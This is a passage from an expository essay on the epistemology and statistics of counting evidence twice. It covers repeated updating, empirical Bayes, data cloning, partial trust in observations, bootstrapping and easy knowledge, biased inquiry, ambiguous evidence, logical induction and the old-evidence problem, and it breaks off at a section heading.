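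If 10,000 coins that each showed seven heads in ten tosses were picked from a large stock with evenly spread biases, about 1,130 of them would favour tails. An agent that updated ten times on each coin's tosses would expect fewer than one. Such an agent also responds too little to new evidence. If ten further tosses of the original coin bring only three heads, an agent that counts every toss once returns to an estimate of 0.5, while one that counted the first ten tosses ten times drops only to 0.66.

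The error is in the likelihood used for the second update. For a coin with bias θ, the probability of the recorded tosses is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and the first update correctly multiplies the credence in each bias by this amount. The agent then knows how the tosses landed, so a correct second update changes nothing, as with the volcanologist's forty eruptions. Multiplying by θ⁷(1 − θ)³ again would be right only for ten new tosses with the same result. The agent at 0.89 can also foresee that the next pass will raise its credence to 0.96, which violates the martingale property.

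Reusing data does harm when each pass takes the previous pass's conclusion as its prior. EM avoids this because, although it uses the same data in every round, it never counts the result of one round as extra evidence in the next.

### Priors chosen to fit the data

An agent can also use its data twice within what looks like a single update. In empirical Bayes, it first chooses the prior that makes the data most probable and then updates that prior on the same data. Here are four beta priors for the coin, with the probability that each gives to the recorded sequence of tosses:

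| Prior | Probability of the ten tosses | Standard deviation after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.00076 | 0.131 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.00155 | 0.100 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.00212 | 0.043 |
| All credence on 0.7 | 0.00222 | 0 |

The fit keeps improving as the prior narrows around 0.7. The probability that a prior gives to the tosses is an average of θ⁷(1 − θ)³ over the biases it allows, and an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, which occurs at θ = 0.7. The best prior therefore puts all its probability there, a limit that repeated updates on the same tosses would approach but never reach. An agent with this prior is certain of the bias after ten tosses, and no later toss can change its mind.

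This collapse also happens in statistical work. In *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, Scott and Berger (2010) studied how to decide which of many candidate factors help predict an outcome. With *m* candidates there are 2ᵐ possible models, from the empty model with no factors to the full model with all of them. The usual prior gives every factor the same unknown probability *p* of belonging in the model, and a common form of empirical Bayes picks the *p* that makes the data most probable. Scott and Berger prove that if the empty model gives the data a higher probability than any other model does, however slightly, the fitted *p* is exactly 0, and the agent becomes certain that no factor matters. If the full model gives the data the highest probability, the fitted *p* is 1, and the agent becomes certain that every factor matters. The proof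 uses the same fact about averages as the coin example.

Suppose there are two candidate factors, and the relative probabilities of the data are 1.00 under the empty model, 0.95 under each one-factor model, and 0.90 under the full model. These data hardly distinguish the models. Empirical Bayes nevertheless sets *p* to 0 and gives the empty model a credence of 1. An agent that starts with every value of *p* equally likely and conditionalizes on the data gives the empty model a credence of 0.35, barely more than its initial one third.

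In simulations with 14 candidate factors, Scott and Berger found that the fitted *p* was exactly 0 or 1 in 16% of data sets with 16 observations each, and in almost 15% of those with 60. Many of these fits may have picked the right model, because the simulations were designed so that the empty or the full model was true in 13% of cases. But an agent can pick the right model without enough evidence to be certain of it. When Scott and Berger drew the true *p* mostly from values near 0 or 1, the fitted *p* was exactly 0 or 1 in nearly half the data sets.

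Scott and Berger don't reject empirical Bayes, and another of their simulations shows why researchers like it. They mixed ten real factors with a growing number of pure noise factors. With 90 noise factors, giving every model the same prior probability produced ten false positives. The fitted prior and a full Bayesian treatment of *p* both produced none. With so many noise factors in the data, the fitted *p* was low, so each factor needed stronger evidence to be accepted.

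### Why many similar cases help

Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, explain the method's success with an example that the statistician Herbert Robbins published in 1951. Each of many hidden quantities equals 1 or −1 and is measured once, with random error of standard deviation 1. Someone who knows nothing else can guess each quantity from the sign of its measurement and will be wrong about 16% of the time. But if most measurements are positive, it would be perverse to keep treating 1 and −1 as equally likely. The average measurement shows roughly what share of the quantities equal 1. If that share is three quarters, the best rule is to guess 1 for any measurement above −0.549 instead of above 0, which reduces the error rate by about a fifth.

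This is legitimate because almost all the information in the fitted prior comes from other cases. Suppose the coin with seven heads is one of a hundred from the same mint, each tossed ten times, and the prior that best fits all the results is Beta(20, 20), on which most of the coins are nearly fair. Updating this prior on seven heads and three tails gives Beta(27, 23). The agent's credence that the coin favours heads is now 0.72, down from 0.89 when the agent considered the coin alone. Fitting the prior has justifiably made the agent less confident, since 990 of the 1,000 tosses were of other coins.

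The coin's own ten tosses still count twice, once in the prior and once in the update. Scott and Berger calculate the error from such double use in a simple case. Each of *m* unknown quantities comes from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown centre, and the agent has one measurement of each, also with variance 1. Empirical Bayes estimates the centre by the average measurement and then treats it as known, which gives each quantity an updated variance of 1/2. A full Bayesian analysis that starts with no preference among possible centres gives 1/2 + 1/(2*m*). For a single quantity, empirical Bayes therefore gives half the correct variance. With ten quantities the correct variance is 0.55, and with a hundred it is 0.505, so the error soon becomes negligible.

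The effect of using the data twice doesn't become negligible for every question. If the agent wants to know the average of all the quantities rather than any one of them, the formulas in Scott and Berger imply a variance of 1/(2*m*) under empirical Bayes and 1/*m* under the full analysis. Empirical Bayes therefore reports a standard deviation about 29% too small, however many cases there are. An error in the estimated centre shifts all the estimates in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel it.

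Sharing information across cases can also mislead about an individual case. Robbins said that the cases need not be related and could be a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. Koenker and Gu call this "a bit disingenuous", because his method already assumes that all the measurements have the same kind of error and that their order carries no information. They also describe the James–Stein estimator, which pulls a set of at least three measurements towards a common value. This reduces the expected total squared error whatever the true values are, but it may not improve the estimate of any particular one. If the coin with seven heads were a trick coin, the ninety-nine fair coins would pull its estimate in the wrong direction.

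In practice, the number of similar cases is often moderate. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) mentions a study of 108 firms, and investigates putting a prior on the unknown prior. The agent then updates its beliefs about the individual cases and their shared prior together, and carries its uncertainty about both into later decisions. This kept the credence in the empty model at 0.35 in the example with two candidate factors.

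### Repeating the data on purpose

In data cloning, which the statistician Subhash Lele and colleagues introduced in 2007, the analyst deliberately repeats the data and then removes the false confidence this creates. Sólymos (2010), in *dclone*, describes the method and a software package for it. The method is for models with many hidden quantities, such as the true sizes of an animal population that researchers have only roughly counted. The likelihood in such a model is hard to calculate because it is an average over every value the hidden quantities might have had. Computer simulation can produce a Bayesian's final credences without this calculation, but those credences depend partly on the prior. Cloning the data many times makes the prior's influence disappear.

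Sólymos imagines *k* observers who repeat an experiment and happen to get exactly the same results. The likelihood is then the original likelihood raised to the power *k*, which peaks in the same place but contains *k* times as much information. When *k* is large, the final distribution therefore centres on the best-fitting value, and its variance is 1/*k* of what a single copy of the data warrants. Multiplying the variance by *k* gives the correct figure.

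For the coin, ten copies gave an estimate of 0.696 and a standard deviation of 0.045. Multiplying the variance by ten raises the standard deviation to 0.143. A hundred copies give an estimate of 0.70 and a corrected standard deviation of 0.145, which matches the textbook standard error for seven heads in ten tosses, √(0.7 × 0.3/10). The Bayesian's 0.131 was slightly lower because the uniform prior added a little information.

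An example in Sólymos shows what happens without the correction. He generated fifty counts from a model with three known parameters and fitted the model to twenty copies of them. For one parameter, whose true value was −0.9, the estimate was −1.08, with a raw standard deviation of 0.073 and a corrected one of 0.328. The raw 95% range ran from −1.23 to −0.94 and missed the true value. The raw ranges for the other two parameters also missed. Ranges of two corrected standard deviations either side of the estimates contain all three true values. This is only one simulated data set, but it shows how large the difference can be. Sólymos notes that the accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the original sample, not the number of copies.

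In *Profile Likelihood for Hierarchical Models Using Data Doubling*, Lele (2023) repeats the data to isolate their contribution. The analyst computes one distribution from the data and another from two copies of them, then divides the second by the first. With the coin, dividing Beta(15, 7) by Beta(8, 4) leaves θ⁷(1 − θ)³, up to a constant. This is the likelihood of the ten tosses, the same factor that the second pass wrongly added.

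Cloning can also show that the data do not determine a parameter. If they do determine it, its raw variance should shrink in proportion to 1/*k*. Sólymos tried a model in which the data determine only the sum of two variances. With fifty copies, the uncertainty had grown and the simulation no longer converged. Similarly, copying the sixty unlabelled cases any number of times would not make a Bayesian surer of the share of *a*.

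Sólymos warns that the correction fails when a parameter lies at the edge of its possible range. If the coin had landed heads ten times out of ten, the best-fitting bias would be 1. The corrected standard deviation would be 0.031 for ten copies and 0.010 for a hundred, and it would keep falling towards zero as more copies were added. The method works well enough away from such edges to remain in use. *Particle Data Cloning for Complex Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025), for example, applies it to equations that describe how a system changes over time.

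### When repetition expresses trust

Every repeat so far counted the data in full. In *Learning with Confidence*, Richardson (2025) considers learners that take in an observation gradually, so going over it again can be legitimate. He distinguishes the probability of a claim from an agent's trust in an observation, which is how far the agent lets the observation change its beliefs. An agent with no trust in an observation ignores it, while one with full trust absorbs it completely, so a second look has no further effect. An agent with partial trust updates partially, and several small updates can add up to a large one.

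Richardson's main example is a neural network that learns to label its inputs. Each training step adjusts the network slightly so that it gives an example's correct label a higher probability. Enough steps on the same example can push that probability towards 1, so the number of steps measures how much the example is trusted. An example that appears five times in the data gets five times the weight, even if nobody intended it. Richardson mentions this as a reason for removing duplicates.

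In the coin example, this defence succeeds completely for the simplest kind of partial update, in which the agent moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the result of conditionalization. If the fraction is one half, the agent's credence that the coin favours heads goes from 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.79 and 0.84. With more passes it approaches 0.89, the credence that a single full update would produce, but never exceeds it. The repeated passes therefore only carry out that one update in stages.

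Another kind of partial update raises the likelihood to a power, which acts as its weight. At a weight of 1/10, one pass over the tosses adds 0.7 of a head and 0.3 of a tail. Richardson proves that the weights of such updates add up in any order, and that Bayes's theorem is the update with a weight of 1. Ten passes at 1/10 therefore give Beta(8, 4), the same as one ordinary update. But this rule has no built-in ceiling:

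| Total weight on the ten tosses | Standard deviation | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.289 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.169 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.045 | Above 0.9999 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 |

A weight below 1 can be sensible. If the agent suspects that about half of the ten reports copy other reports, it should give the set less weight than ten separate tosses. A weight of 1 already treats all ten reports as genuine, independent and certainly correct. The agent cannot trust them more than that, so repeating them to raise the weight above 1 is double counting, which adds tosses that never took place.

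Richardson's own axioms allow for this limit. The rule for combining two updates applies to independent observations, and the paper introduces it by saying that an agent should take in information "to the extent that it is novel". The same condition applies to the Kalman filter, which combines an existing estimate with a noisy sensor reading. If each has a variance of 1, the best new estimate is halfway between them and has a variance of 1/2. Using the same reading again would reduce the variance to 1/3, as though a second sensor had agreed with the first. The filter's formula for weighting a reading assumes that the reading's error is independent of the errors already in the estimate, which is false when a reading is repeated.

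Richardson leaves open how much trust observations in general deserve, and points out that the answer need not depend on accuracy alone. Someone who trains a program to screen job applications may give past hiring decisions little weight because they were discriminatory, even if the records are correct. Someone else may repeat an example many times because it is vital that the program label it correctly. Both are reasonable ways to shape what a program does. But if the program then gives a label a probability of 0.9999, the figure partly reflects what its trainer wanted, and nobody should read it as the credence the data support.

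The volcanologist could use the defence of partial updates if she had at first given the forty eruptions too little weight, perhaps because she wrongly doubted the older reports. Rereading the record could then justifiably raise her credence to the level the full record supports, but no further. To know when she had reached that level, she would need to know how much weight she had already given the record, and she didn't keep track of that while revising the theory over the winter.

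## Whether confidence may rise without new evidence

The agent that updated ten times on the same ten tosses and the agent that counted imputed cases as observed both knew before each pass which way their credence would move. Philosophers have a general argument against such rises, which does not depend on the details of the procedure that produces them.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in some claim and is about to run a procedure. The argument has three premises:

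- Foresight: the agent knows that its credence will be 0.9 afterwards, whatever happens on the way.
- Transparency: if 0.9 will then be the justified credence, the agent can work this out in advance.
- Deference: if the agent can already work out that 0.9 will be justified later, then 0.9 is justified now.

So a confidence of 0.9 will be justified after the procedure only if it is justified already, which means the procedure adds no support. If 0.9 is justified already, the agent can adopt it without running the procedure.

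The foresight premise can be weakened from a certain rise in credence to an expected one. By the martingale property, an agent that will conditionalize cannot expect its credence to rise on average.

Deference to one's later beliefs is reasonable as long as one will know at least as much later as one does now. Titelbaum describes an exception in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Someone has evidence for a claim and a good reason to distrust that evidence, and she knows she will soon forget the reason but not the evidence. She will then be justified in believing the claim, but that is no reason to believe it now. Most of the dispute, however, is about transparency, since an agent may be unable to tell what its evidence is, what that evidence supports or what follows from it.

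### A gauge checked against itself

The best-known example of a suspicious rise in confidence comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who published it in 2000 as an objection to reliabilism. On a simple version of that view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer has any reason to think the process reliable. Vogel's driver, Roxanne, has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence about whether it is reliable. She sees that the gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and then concludes that the reading matches the tank. Reliabilism counts the first two beliefs as justified because her eyes and the gauge are both reliable, and the third follows from them. After many days she has a long record of matches and no misses, so she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way.

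A Bayesian in Roxanne's position would learn nothing about the gauge's accuracy from its readings. Suppose the gauge has five marks and the tank is equally likely to be at any of them each day. She gives equal credence to two hypotheses, that the gauge always matches the tank and that its needle points to a mark at random. Under both hypotheses, every reading has a probability of one fifth, so no series of readings favours either. But suppose she treats her conclusion that the tank is full as a second observation. The match between the reading and the tank then has a probability of 1 if the gauge is accurate and one fifth if the needle is random. Her credence that the gauge is accurate rises to 5/6 after one look, and after ten days the odds are nearly ten million to one. She has made the same mistake as the agent that counted its imputed cases.

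The problem remains even without the final generalization from many days to all days. Titelbaum removes that step by supposing that Roxanne knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. After a single look, she can then deduce that it is reliable. The deduction needs only closure, the principle that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends well beyond reliabilism, to every theory on which a source can justify beliefs before we have any reason to think the source reliable. He called this the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride 2017) discusses a case in which Cohen's son wants a red table but worries that the one in the shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red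 lights. His son would be right to find this unhelpful.

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version with coloured cards. A man who has no idea whether his colour vision works looks at cards held up by a helper. He judges each card's colour by looking, notes that the card is the colour it looks, and ends with a perfect score. Cohen objects that the man could have known his score before seeing any cards, and a test whose success is known in advance cannot confirm anything. Cohen does allow that the steadiness of the colours is slight evidence of good vision, since they might have seemed to flicker or change. But a person who always saw red things as green would have got the same steady results.

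Vogel's own remedy was to forbid using a rule to establish its own reliability. Cohen replies with a case in which an oracle announces that the man's colour vision is reliable if it works a certain number of times in a row. If the man is justified in believing he has a perfect score, he can now deduce that his colour vision is reliable, so Vogel must either accept that conclusion or give up closure. Cohen thinks the mistake comes earlier, because the man was never justified in believing he had a perfect score. *Proper bootstrapping* (Douven and Kelp, 2013) opposes a blanket ban on this kind of reasoning and argues that fairly modest restrictions are enough. A gauge can provide some evidence about itself. If Roxanne drove for six hours and the needle didn't move, that would count against the gauge, so a needle that falls as she drives counts slightly in its favour.

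Cohen concludes that no source can justify beliefs unless we already have justification for thinking it reliable. This can lead to scepticism, since it is hard to see how we could have reason to trust our senses before using them. He answers that we can get such a reason by reasoning from a supposition. Without looking at a card, I suppose that it looks red, infer within the supposition that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. On this view, the man was justified in trusting his eyes from the start, and the test with the cards added nothing to that justification.

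Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, objects that the experience of a card's looking red justifies the belief that it is red, and someone who merely supposes that it looks red isn't having that experience. *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016) replies that anyone who accepts the rule from "looks red" to "is red" has justification for trusting perception before any experience. Van Cleve had earlier argued that any theory that blocks reasoning like Roxanne's leads to scepticism, which would be reason enough to accept easy knowledge. But that threat arises only for sources as basic as perception, which we cannot check without using them. Roxanne can check her gauge with a dipstick, and a volcanologist can check a hypothesis against the next eruption.

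### Tests that cannot fail

Titelbaum locates the fault in no-lose investigations. Before such an investigation, the agent isn't justified in believing a claim, but she knows that nothing in the investigation will justify her in denying it and that, if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is not. The jester will obey, because he would be killed for disobeying. The rumour is true, and so is every story the king hears. On some theories, the king has learned that the rumour is true simply because the testimony was reliable. Titelbaum finds this absurd, since the king ordered favourable evidence and knew beforehand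 that he would get it.

Deference alone doesn't rule the case out, because the king knows in advance only that he will be justified if the rumour is true. Titelbaum therefore adds a form of transparency, on which an agent who lacks justification for a belief is always justified in believing that she lacks it. Suppose the king ended the evening without justification. He could then tell that he lacked it, and since he knows that a true rumour would have given it to him, he could conclude that the rumour was false. But he knew that the evening could not justify that conclusion, so he must end up justified. He can work this out beforehand, so by deference he was justified before the jester began, which contradicts the description of the case. Closure, deference and this form of transparency together rule out no-lose investigations.

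Vogel had anticipated the complaint that Roxanne's method could produce only one answer. He pointed out that the process by which I tell that I am conscious can never return the answer "no", yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that I am justified in believing that I am conscious whenever I can ask, so there is no earlier stage at which I lack justification and could gain it. In a no-lose investigation, however, the agent gains justification from a test that could have had only one result.

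A theory can avoid such investigations without Titelbaum's extra premise, but each alternative has a drawback. The theory can deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything, deny closure, or include the philosopher Crispin Wright's view that we are entitled to trust basic sources such as perception without first justifying that trust. Titelbaum suspects that there are no other options, though he hasn't proved it. If he is right, a reliabilist who keeps closure must accept that the king has learned something.

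### Arranging for good news

An investigator might try to make a welcome conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers someone who would love to learn that his colleagues like him but would rather not learn that they don't. Perhaps he can investigate in a way that will probably bring good news. Derek Parfit thought something like this was possible, and suggested that a person who wants to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

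Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the agent can expect it to increase the evidence's support for that claim on average. He argues that nobody can knowingly arrange this. A juror who has heard only the prosecution knows that it chose facts that look bad for the defendant, so she should become more suspicious only if they look worse than she expected. Likewise, someone who picks up a believer's book expects it to contain some good arguments and should already have allowed for them. Asking a friend to speak up only if the news is good doesn't help either, because silence then becomes bad news. Salow accepts that selective reading may well change what people believe, because they often fail to allow for how their evidence was selected, but he denies that it biases what their total evidence supports.

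Choosing a stopping rule doesn't let an agent choose which hypothesis the data will support. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and the agent hopes it is biased. The agent decides to toss until heads outnumber tails, which is bound to happen eventually. If this happens on the first or third toss, the record favours bias. If it happens on the fifth toss or later, the record favours fairness, because a biased coin would probably have given heads the lead sooner.

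Salow's general proof requires transparency in the form of an access principle, under which an agent's evidence always settles what is and isn't part of that evidence. He proves that if the principle holds, nobody can expect an inquiry to favour one answer, and that any exception would let someone set up a biased inquiry. Since biased inquiry seems absurd to him, he concludes that the principle is true.

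### Evidence that an agent cannot identify

Many philosophers, called externalists, reject the access principle. They hold that an agent's evidence depends partly on facts about the world that the agent may be unable to detect. They say that when I look at a red wall in good light, my evidence includes the fact that the wall is red. If the wall is white and lit by a red lamp, my evidence includes only that it looks red, but I cannot tell that anything is missing.

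Salow describes how someone could exploit this deliberately. A man who wants to be liked asks a well-informed friend to paint a white wall red if he is popular, and to shine a red light on it otherwise. He then looks at the wall, which looks red either way. Suppose he starts with a confidence of 0.5 that he is popular. The externalist must say that his evidence now supports his popularity to degree 1 if he is popular, and still to degree 0.5 if he isn't. The expected degree of support is therefore 0.75, and there was no risk of it falling below 0.5.

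An externalist may answer that the man should not become more confident, since he can't tell which evidence he received. So Salow adds a bird call, on the parallel assumption that hearing a real bird proves that one is nearby while hearing a bird flute proves nothing. If the man is popular, the friend provides a red wall and a real bird. If not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to fake. The probability that the man is popular is then 1/2, and the probability of each kind of fake is 1/4. If both are real, his evidence proves that he is popular. If one is fake, the real one rules out only the possibility that it was the fake one, which leaves popularity at 1/2 against 1/4, or 2/3. The man can therefore know in advance that his evidence will support his popularity to at least 2/3, so the externalist can no longer say that the man can't tell whether he received favourable evidence.

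Salow thinks the best opposing argument comes from Brian Weatherson. A rational person can be wrong about almost anything, and only truths can be evidence, so a rational person may believe something false and mistake it for evidence. If the access principle were true, that mistake would be irrational, which seems harsh. Salow admits that some readers will prefer to give up his conclusion and accept that biased inquiry is possible.

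The choice matters less for an agent that fits hypotheses to old data. In the externalist's examples, the agent gains support by looking at a real wall or hearing a real bird. The volcanologist made no new observations during the winter. She might be wrong about what the record contains, but reworking the theory to fit the record doesn't make the record more accurate.

### Ambiguous evidence

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when an agent can know what it has observed and still be unsure how to respond, and he argues that such evidence makes some predictable shifts in confidence rational. In his main example, a fair coin is tossed and Haley is shown a string of letters and blanks, which can be completed to make an English word only if the coin landed heads. She has seven seconds to search for a word and then states her credence in heads. When there is a word, she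 finds it half the time.

| What happens | Probability | Credence in heads, standard model | Credence in heads, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

In the standard model, she learns only whether she found a word, and her average credence in heads stays at one half. She can expect to learn something from the search, but she can't expect it to favour heads. Dorst thinks this model leaves out how the string looks. A string that has a completion may look more like a word, and her knowledge of English lets her respond to this even when she can't name the word. But she can't be sure that she is responding to it, so she doesn't know whether 1/3 or 2/3 is the rational credence. If she finds a word, she can be certain that the coin landed heads.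 So her credence moves further on average when the coin lands heads, and she can expect it to rise to about 0.58.

Dorst defends this as rational because the credences in his model are never less accurate than those in the standard one, and are more accurate when she misses a word. In his experiment, people whose puzzles could be completed if the coin landed heads ended with an average credence in heads of 57.7%, while those whose puzzles could be completed if it landed tails ended at 36.3%. The groups moved apart much less when participants instead saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave some strong and some weak evidence but little ambiguity. This shows that an experimenter can predict how people's credences will shift, but not that the shifted credences were rational.

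Critiques such as *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defend the standard view. A standard Bayesian can say that if Haley's credence responds to how the string looks, she has learned something about how it looks and should conditionalize on exactly that. Her average credence would then return to one half. Dorst answers that people can be sensitive to a feature without being certain that it is there. Mathematics cannot settle the dispute, because both models are consistent. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent can always tell what it has learned.

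Even if Dorst is right, his argument does not make every foreseeable rise in confidence rational. He counts a single update as rational only if the agent should expect it to improve its decisions, whatever they are about. An agent with probability *s* of ending with a credence of *t* or above must therefore already have a credence of at least *s* × *t*, which is *t* itself if the agent is certain to end there. Haley's update meets this condition, since she might drop to 1/3. So does the wall without the bird call, which has the same structure as Dorst's simplest model. The wall with the bird call fails, because someone who starts at 1/2 is certain to end at 2/3. By the same rule, the volcanologist at 0.6 could be at most two-thirds sure that a single rational revision would take her to 0.9.

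Dorst can get larger predictable shifts only by relaxing this condition. If Haley does many searches and forgets each string afterwards, she can predict with great confidence that she will become almost certain that most of the coins landed heads. Each search should make her more accurate about the coins, although she can foresee that the whole series will make her overconfident. Dorst accepts this because Haley forgets only details that she has no reason to care about. He recognizes that some readers will reject this and insist that a rational update must be worth having for every question.

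### Learning by calculation

The argument seems to prove too much, because people often learn by thinking. A mathematician who finds a proof becomes certain of a theorem without observing anything new. The usual probability axioms don't allow for this, because as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them, every tautology has probability 1, so an agent that obeys them has no logical truths left to learn. Salow's proof also assumes an agent that knows all of logic and never thinks of a new possibility. He leaves open whether someone could bias an armchair inquiry, like the one the volcanologist spent her winter on, which tries to establish what the old evidence supported all along.

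A calculation can be surprising even though its result never depended on chance. Suppose an agent wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. The number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about 41% of numbers of that size that pass those tests are prime, so 0.41 is a sensible credence before calculating. Afterwards the credence will be 1 or 0. The agent can be sure that the calculation will make it more confident of the answer, but it expects the credence to rise to 1 with 41% probability and fall to 0 with 59% probability, so the average is still 0.41. The same holds for each step. One in seven such numbers is divisible by 7, so if 8,633 turns out not to be, the credence should rise to about 0.48, because the test could have reduced it to 0. The full calculation shows that 8,633 is 89 times 97, which lowers the credence to 0.

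If the agent could predict that the calculation would come out as "prime", that prediction would be a reason to think the number prime, and the agent should raise its credence before calculating. The same holds for anything else it can foresee with little computation, so the calculation is left to reveal only what the agent could not foresee. The agent can therefore expect to learn from the calculation without knowing whether its credence will rise or fall.

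In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber suggested how to bring such learning into the Bayesian framework. His agent can be unsure whether a theory entails a result, and gives that logical claim a credence like any other. Suppose the volcanologist has a credence of 0.6 in a theory, and thinks it equally likely that the theory does or doesn't imply the long quiet spells that she already knows follow large eruptions. If discovering that it does would justify raising her credence in the theory to 0.8, discovering that it doesn't must lower it to 0.4. Garber still assumes that the agent knows the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", and his proposal leaves open how confident one should be about a theorem before proving it.

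*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses that problem with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. They require that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices of some kind of statement kept rising predictably, a trader could repeatedly buy early and sell late, so the algorithm must eventually eliminate such patterns. They prove that, in the long run, the algorithm's probabilities agree with its own expectations of its later probabilities. An agent that learns by pure reasoning can therefore come to have the martingale property. However, the guarantee applies only in the limit, with no date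 by which the predictable drift will be gone, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

Credence may therefore rise through reasoning alone, without a new observation. This does not refute the argument from foreseeable rises, because that argument assumes that the person can foresee the rise, and someone doing a genuine calculation cannot.

### A rule that strengthens its own opinion

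Suppose an agent always moves further towards the answer it already favours. At each step it updates as if a second, independent source had reported the same odds as its current credence. Starting from 0.6, its credence rises to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. If it started from 0.4, its credence would fall towards 0 by the same amounts.

The agent can calculate all these numbers before the first step, so if its evidence justifies 0.998 at the end, it already did at the start. If its evidence justified 0.6 at the start, it still does, and each step takes the agent further beyond what its evidence supports. None of the objections justifies this rise in confidence. The agent makes no new contact with the world, unlike in the externalist's cases. It is certain to end above its present credence, which even Dorst's condition forbids for a single update. And although it performs a calculation, the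 result depends only on its own opinion and would be the same whether the claim was true or false.

A variant is harder to catch. Suppose that the agent starts at exactly 0.5 and a random disturbance tips it one way or the other, after which the same rule takes it close to 0 or 1. Each direction is equally likely, so its average future credence is 0.5 and the martingale property holds. Yet the final credence is as unjustified as before. A revision must therefore meet a stronger condition, which Salow mentions as the usual form of the reflection principle, and which here has to hold for the revision's result:

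*p*(*A* | the revision ends at credence *x*) = *x*

The agent's credence in the claim, conditional on the revision ending at 0.9, must already be 0.9. The calculation about 8,633 meets this condition because the number is certainly prime if a correct calculation will show that it is. The random disturbance does not, because the claim is still only 50% likely if the disturbance will push the agent towards 1.

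Whether the volcanologist may raise her credence in the theory depends on what she could have expected in the autumn. Suppose her credence was 0.6, she gave herself an even chance of finding a version that fitted all forty eruptions closely, and finding one would justify raising her credence to 0.9. Failing to find one should then have lowered it to 0.3. But if she was sure to find one whatever the record contained, finding it gave her no new evidence, and her credence should still be 0.6.

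## Whether a hypothesis made to fit known data is supported by them

So far the volcanologist has been revising a theory she already gave some credence. But over the winter she might also have come up with a theory she had never thought of, one that explains the forty eruptions better than any earlier theory. Scientists often treat such a fit as strong evidence, even though the data are old.

### Mercury and general relativity

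With every orbit, the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity can explain. Astronomers had known about the extra shift for more than half a century when Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that it followed from his new theory, general relativity. He had not used it to construct the theory. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, reports that almost all physicists, then and now, have regarded Mercury's orbit as the strongest of the theory's three early tests, ahead of the bending of starlight by the Sun.

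In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that conditionalization gives this evidence no force at all. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, quotes his argument, which needs only Bayes's theorem. For a theory *T* and evidence *e*,

*p*(*T* | *e*) = *p*(*T*) × *p*(*e* | *T*) / *p*(*e*)

If an agent already knows *e*, then *p*(*e*) and *p*(*e* | *T*) are both 1. By Bayes' theorem, *p*(*T* | *e*) then equals *p*(*T*), so *e* does not confirm *T*. By this reasoning, Copernicus's theory would get no support from centuries of earlier observations, and Newton's would get none from Kepler's laws.

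One of two puzzles Garber separates is why we still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, although it no longer changes anyone's mind. The usual reply is that if we had not known about the orbit, learning about it would have raised our credence in the theory. Garber accepts some version of this but notes that it leaves details to be worked out, such as what our other credences would have been. The difficulty is worse for a theory built to fit its data. If the volcanologist had not known about the forty eruptions, she would not have had her theory, so she would have had no credence in it to raise.

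The other puzzle is how Mercury's orbit actually made Einstein more confident in 1915, which a counterfactual rise in confidence cannot explain. Garber answers that Einstein learned by reasoning that his theory implied the orbit.

Howson thinks this answer gives the credit to the wrong thing, since it implies that a piece of mathematics confirmed general relativity and the planet did not. The discovery may have caused Einstein's confidence, he says, but so might a drug. He uses Bayes's theorem in another form:

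odds on *T* after *e* = odds on *T* before *e* × *p*(*e* | *T*) / *p*(*e* | *T* is false)

The probabilities on the right measure how strongly we should expect the evidence under each theory, whether or not anyone has already observed it. As an invented example, suppose our other knowledge put the odds at 50 to 1 against general relativity, and the observed shift had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring if the theory was false. General relativity implies the shift, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 10,000, making them 200 to 1 in favour.

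This lets old evidence support a theory again, but it needs starting odds that do not already take the evidence into account. Howson would base them on such things as a theory's simplicity and how well it unifies what we know, though he admits that these will not produce a precise number. The imprecision hardly matters for Mercury, because the evidence is strong enough to outweigh a wide range of starting odds. It matters much more for a hypothesis concocted to explain a single result. Such a hypothesis can fit that result as well as general relativity fits Mercury's orbit, so only its starting odds can keep it from looking equally well supported.

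### Theories that had no prior probability

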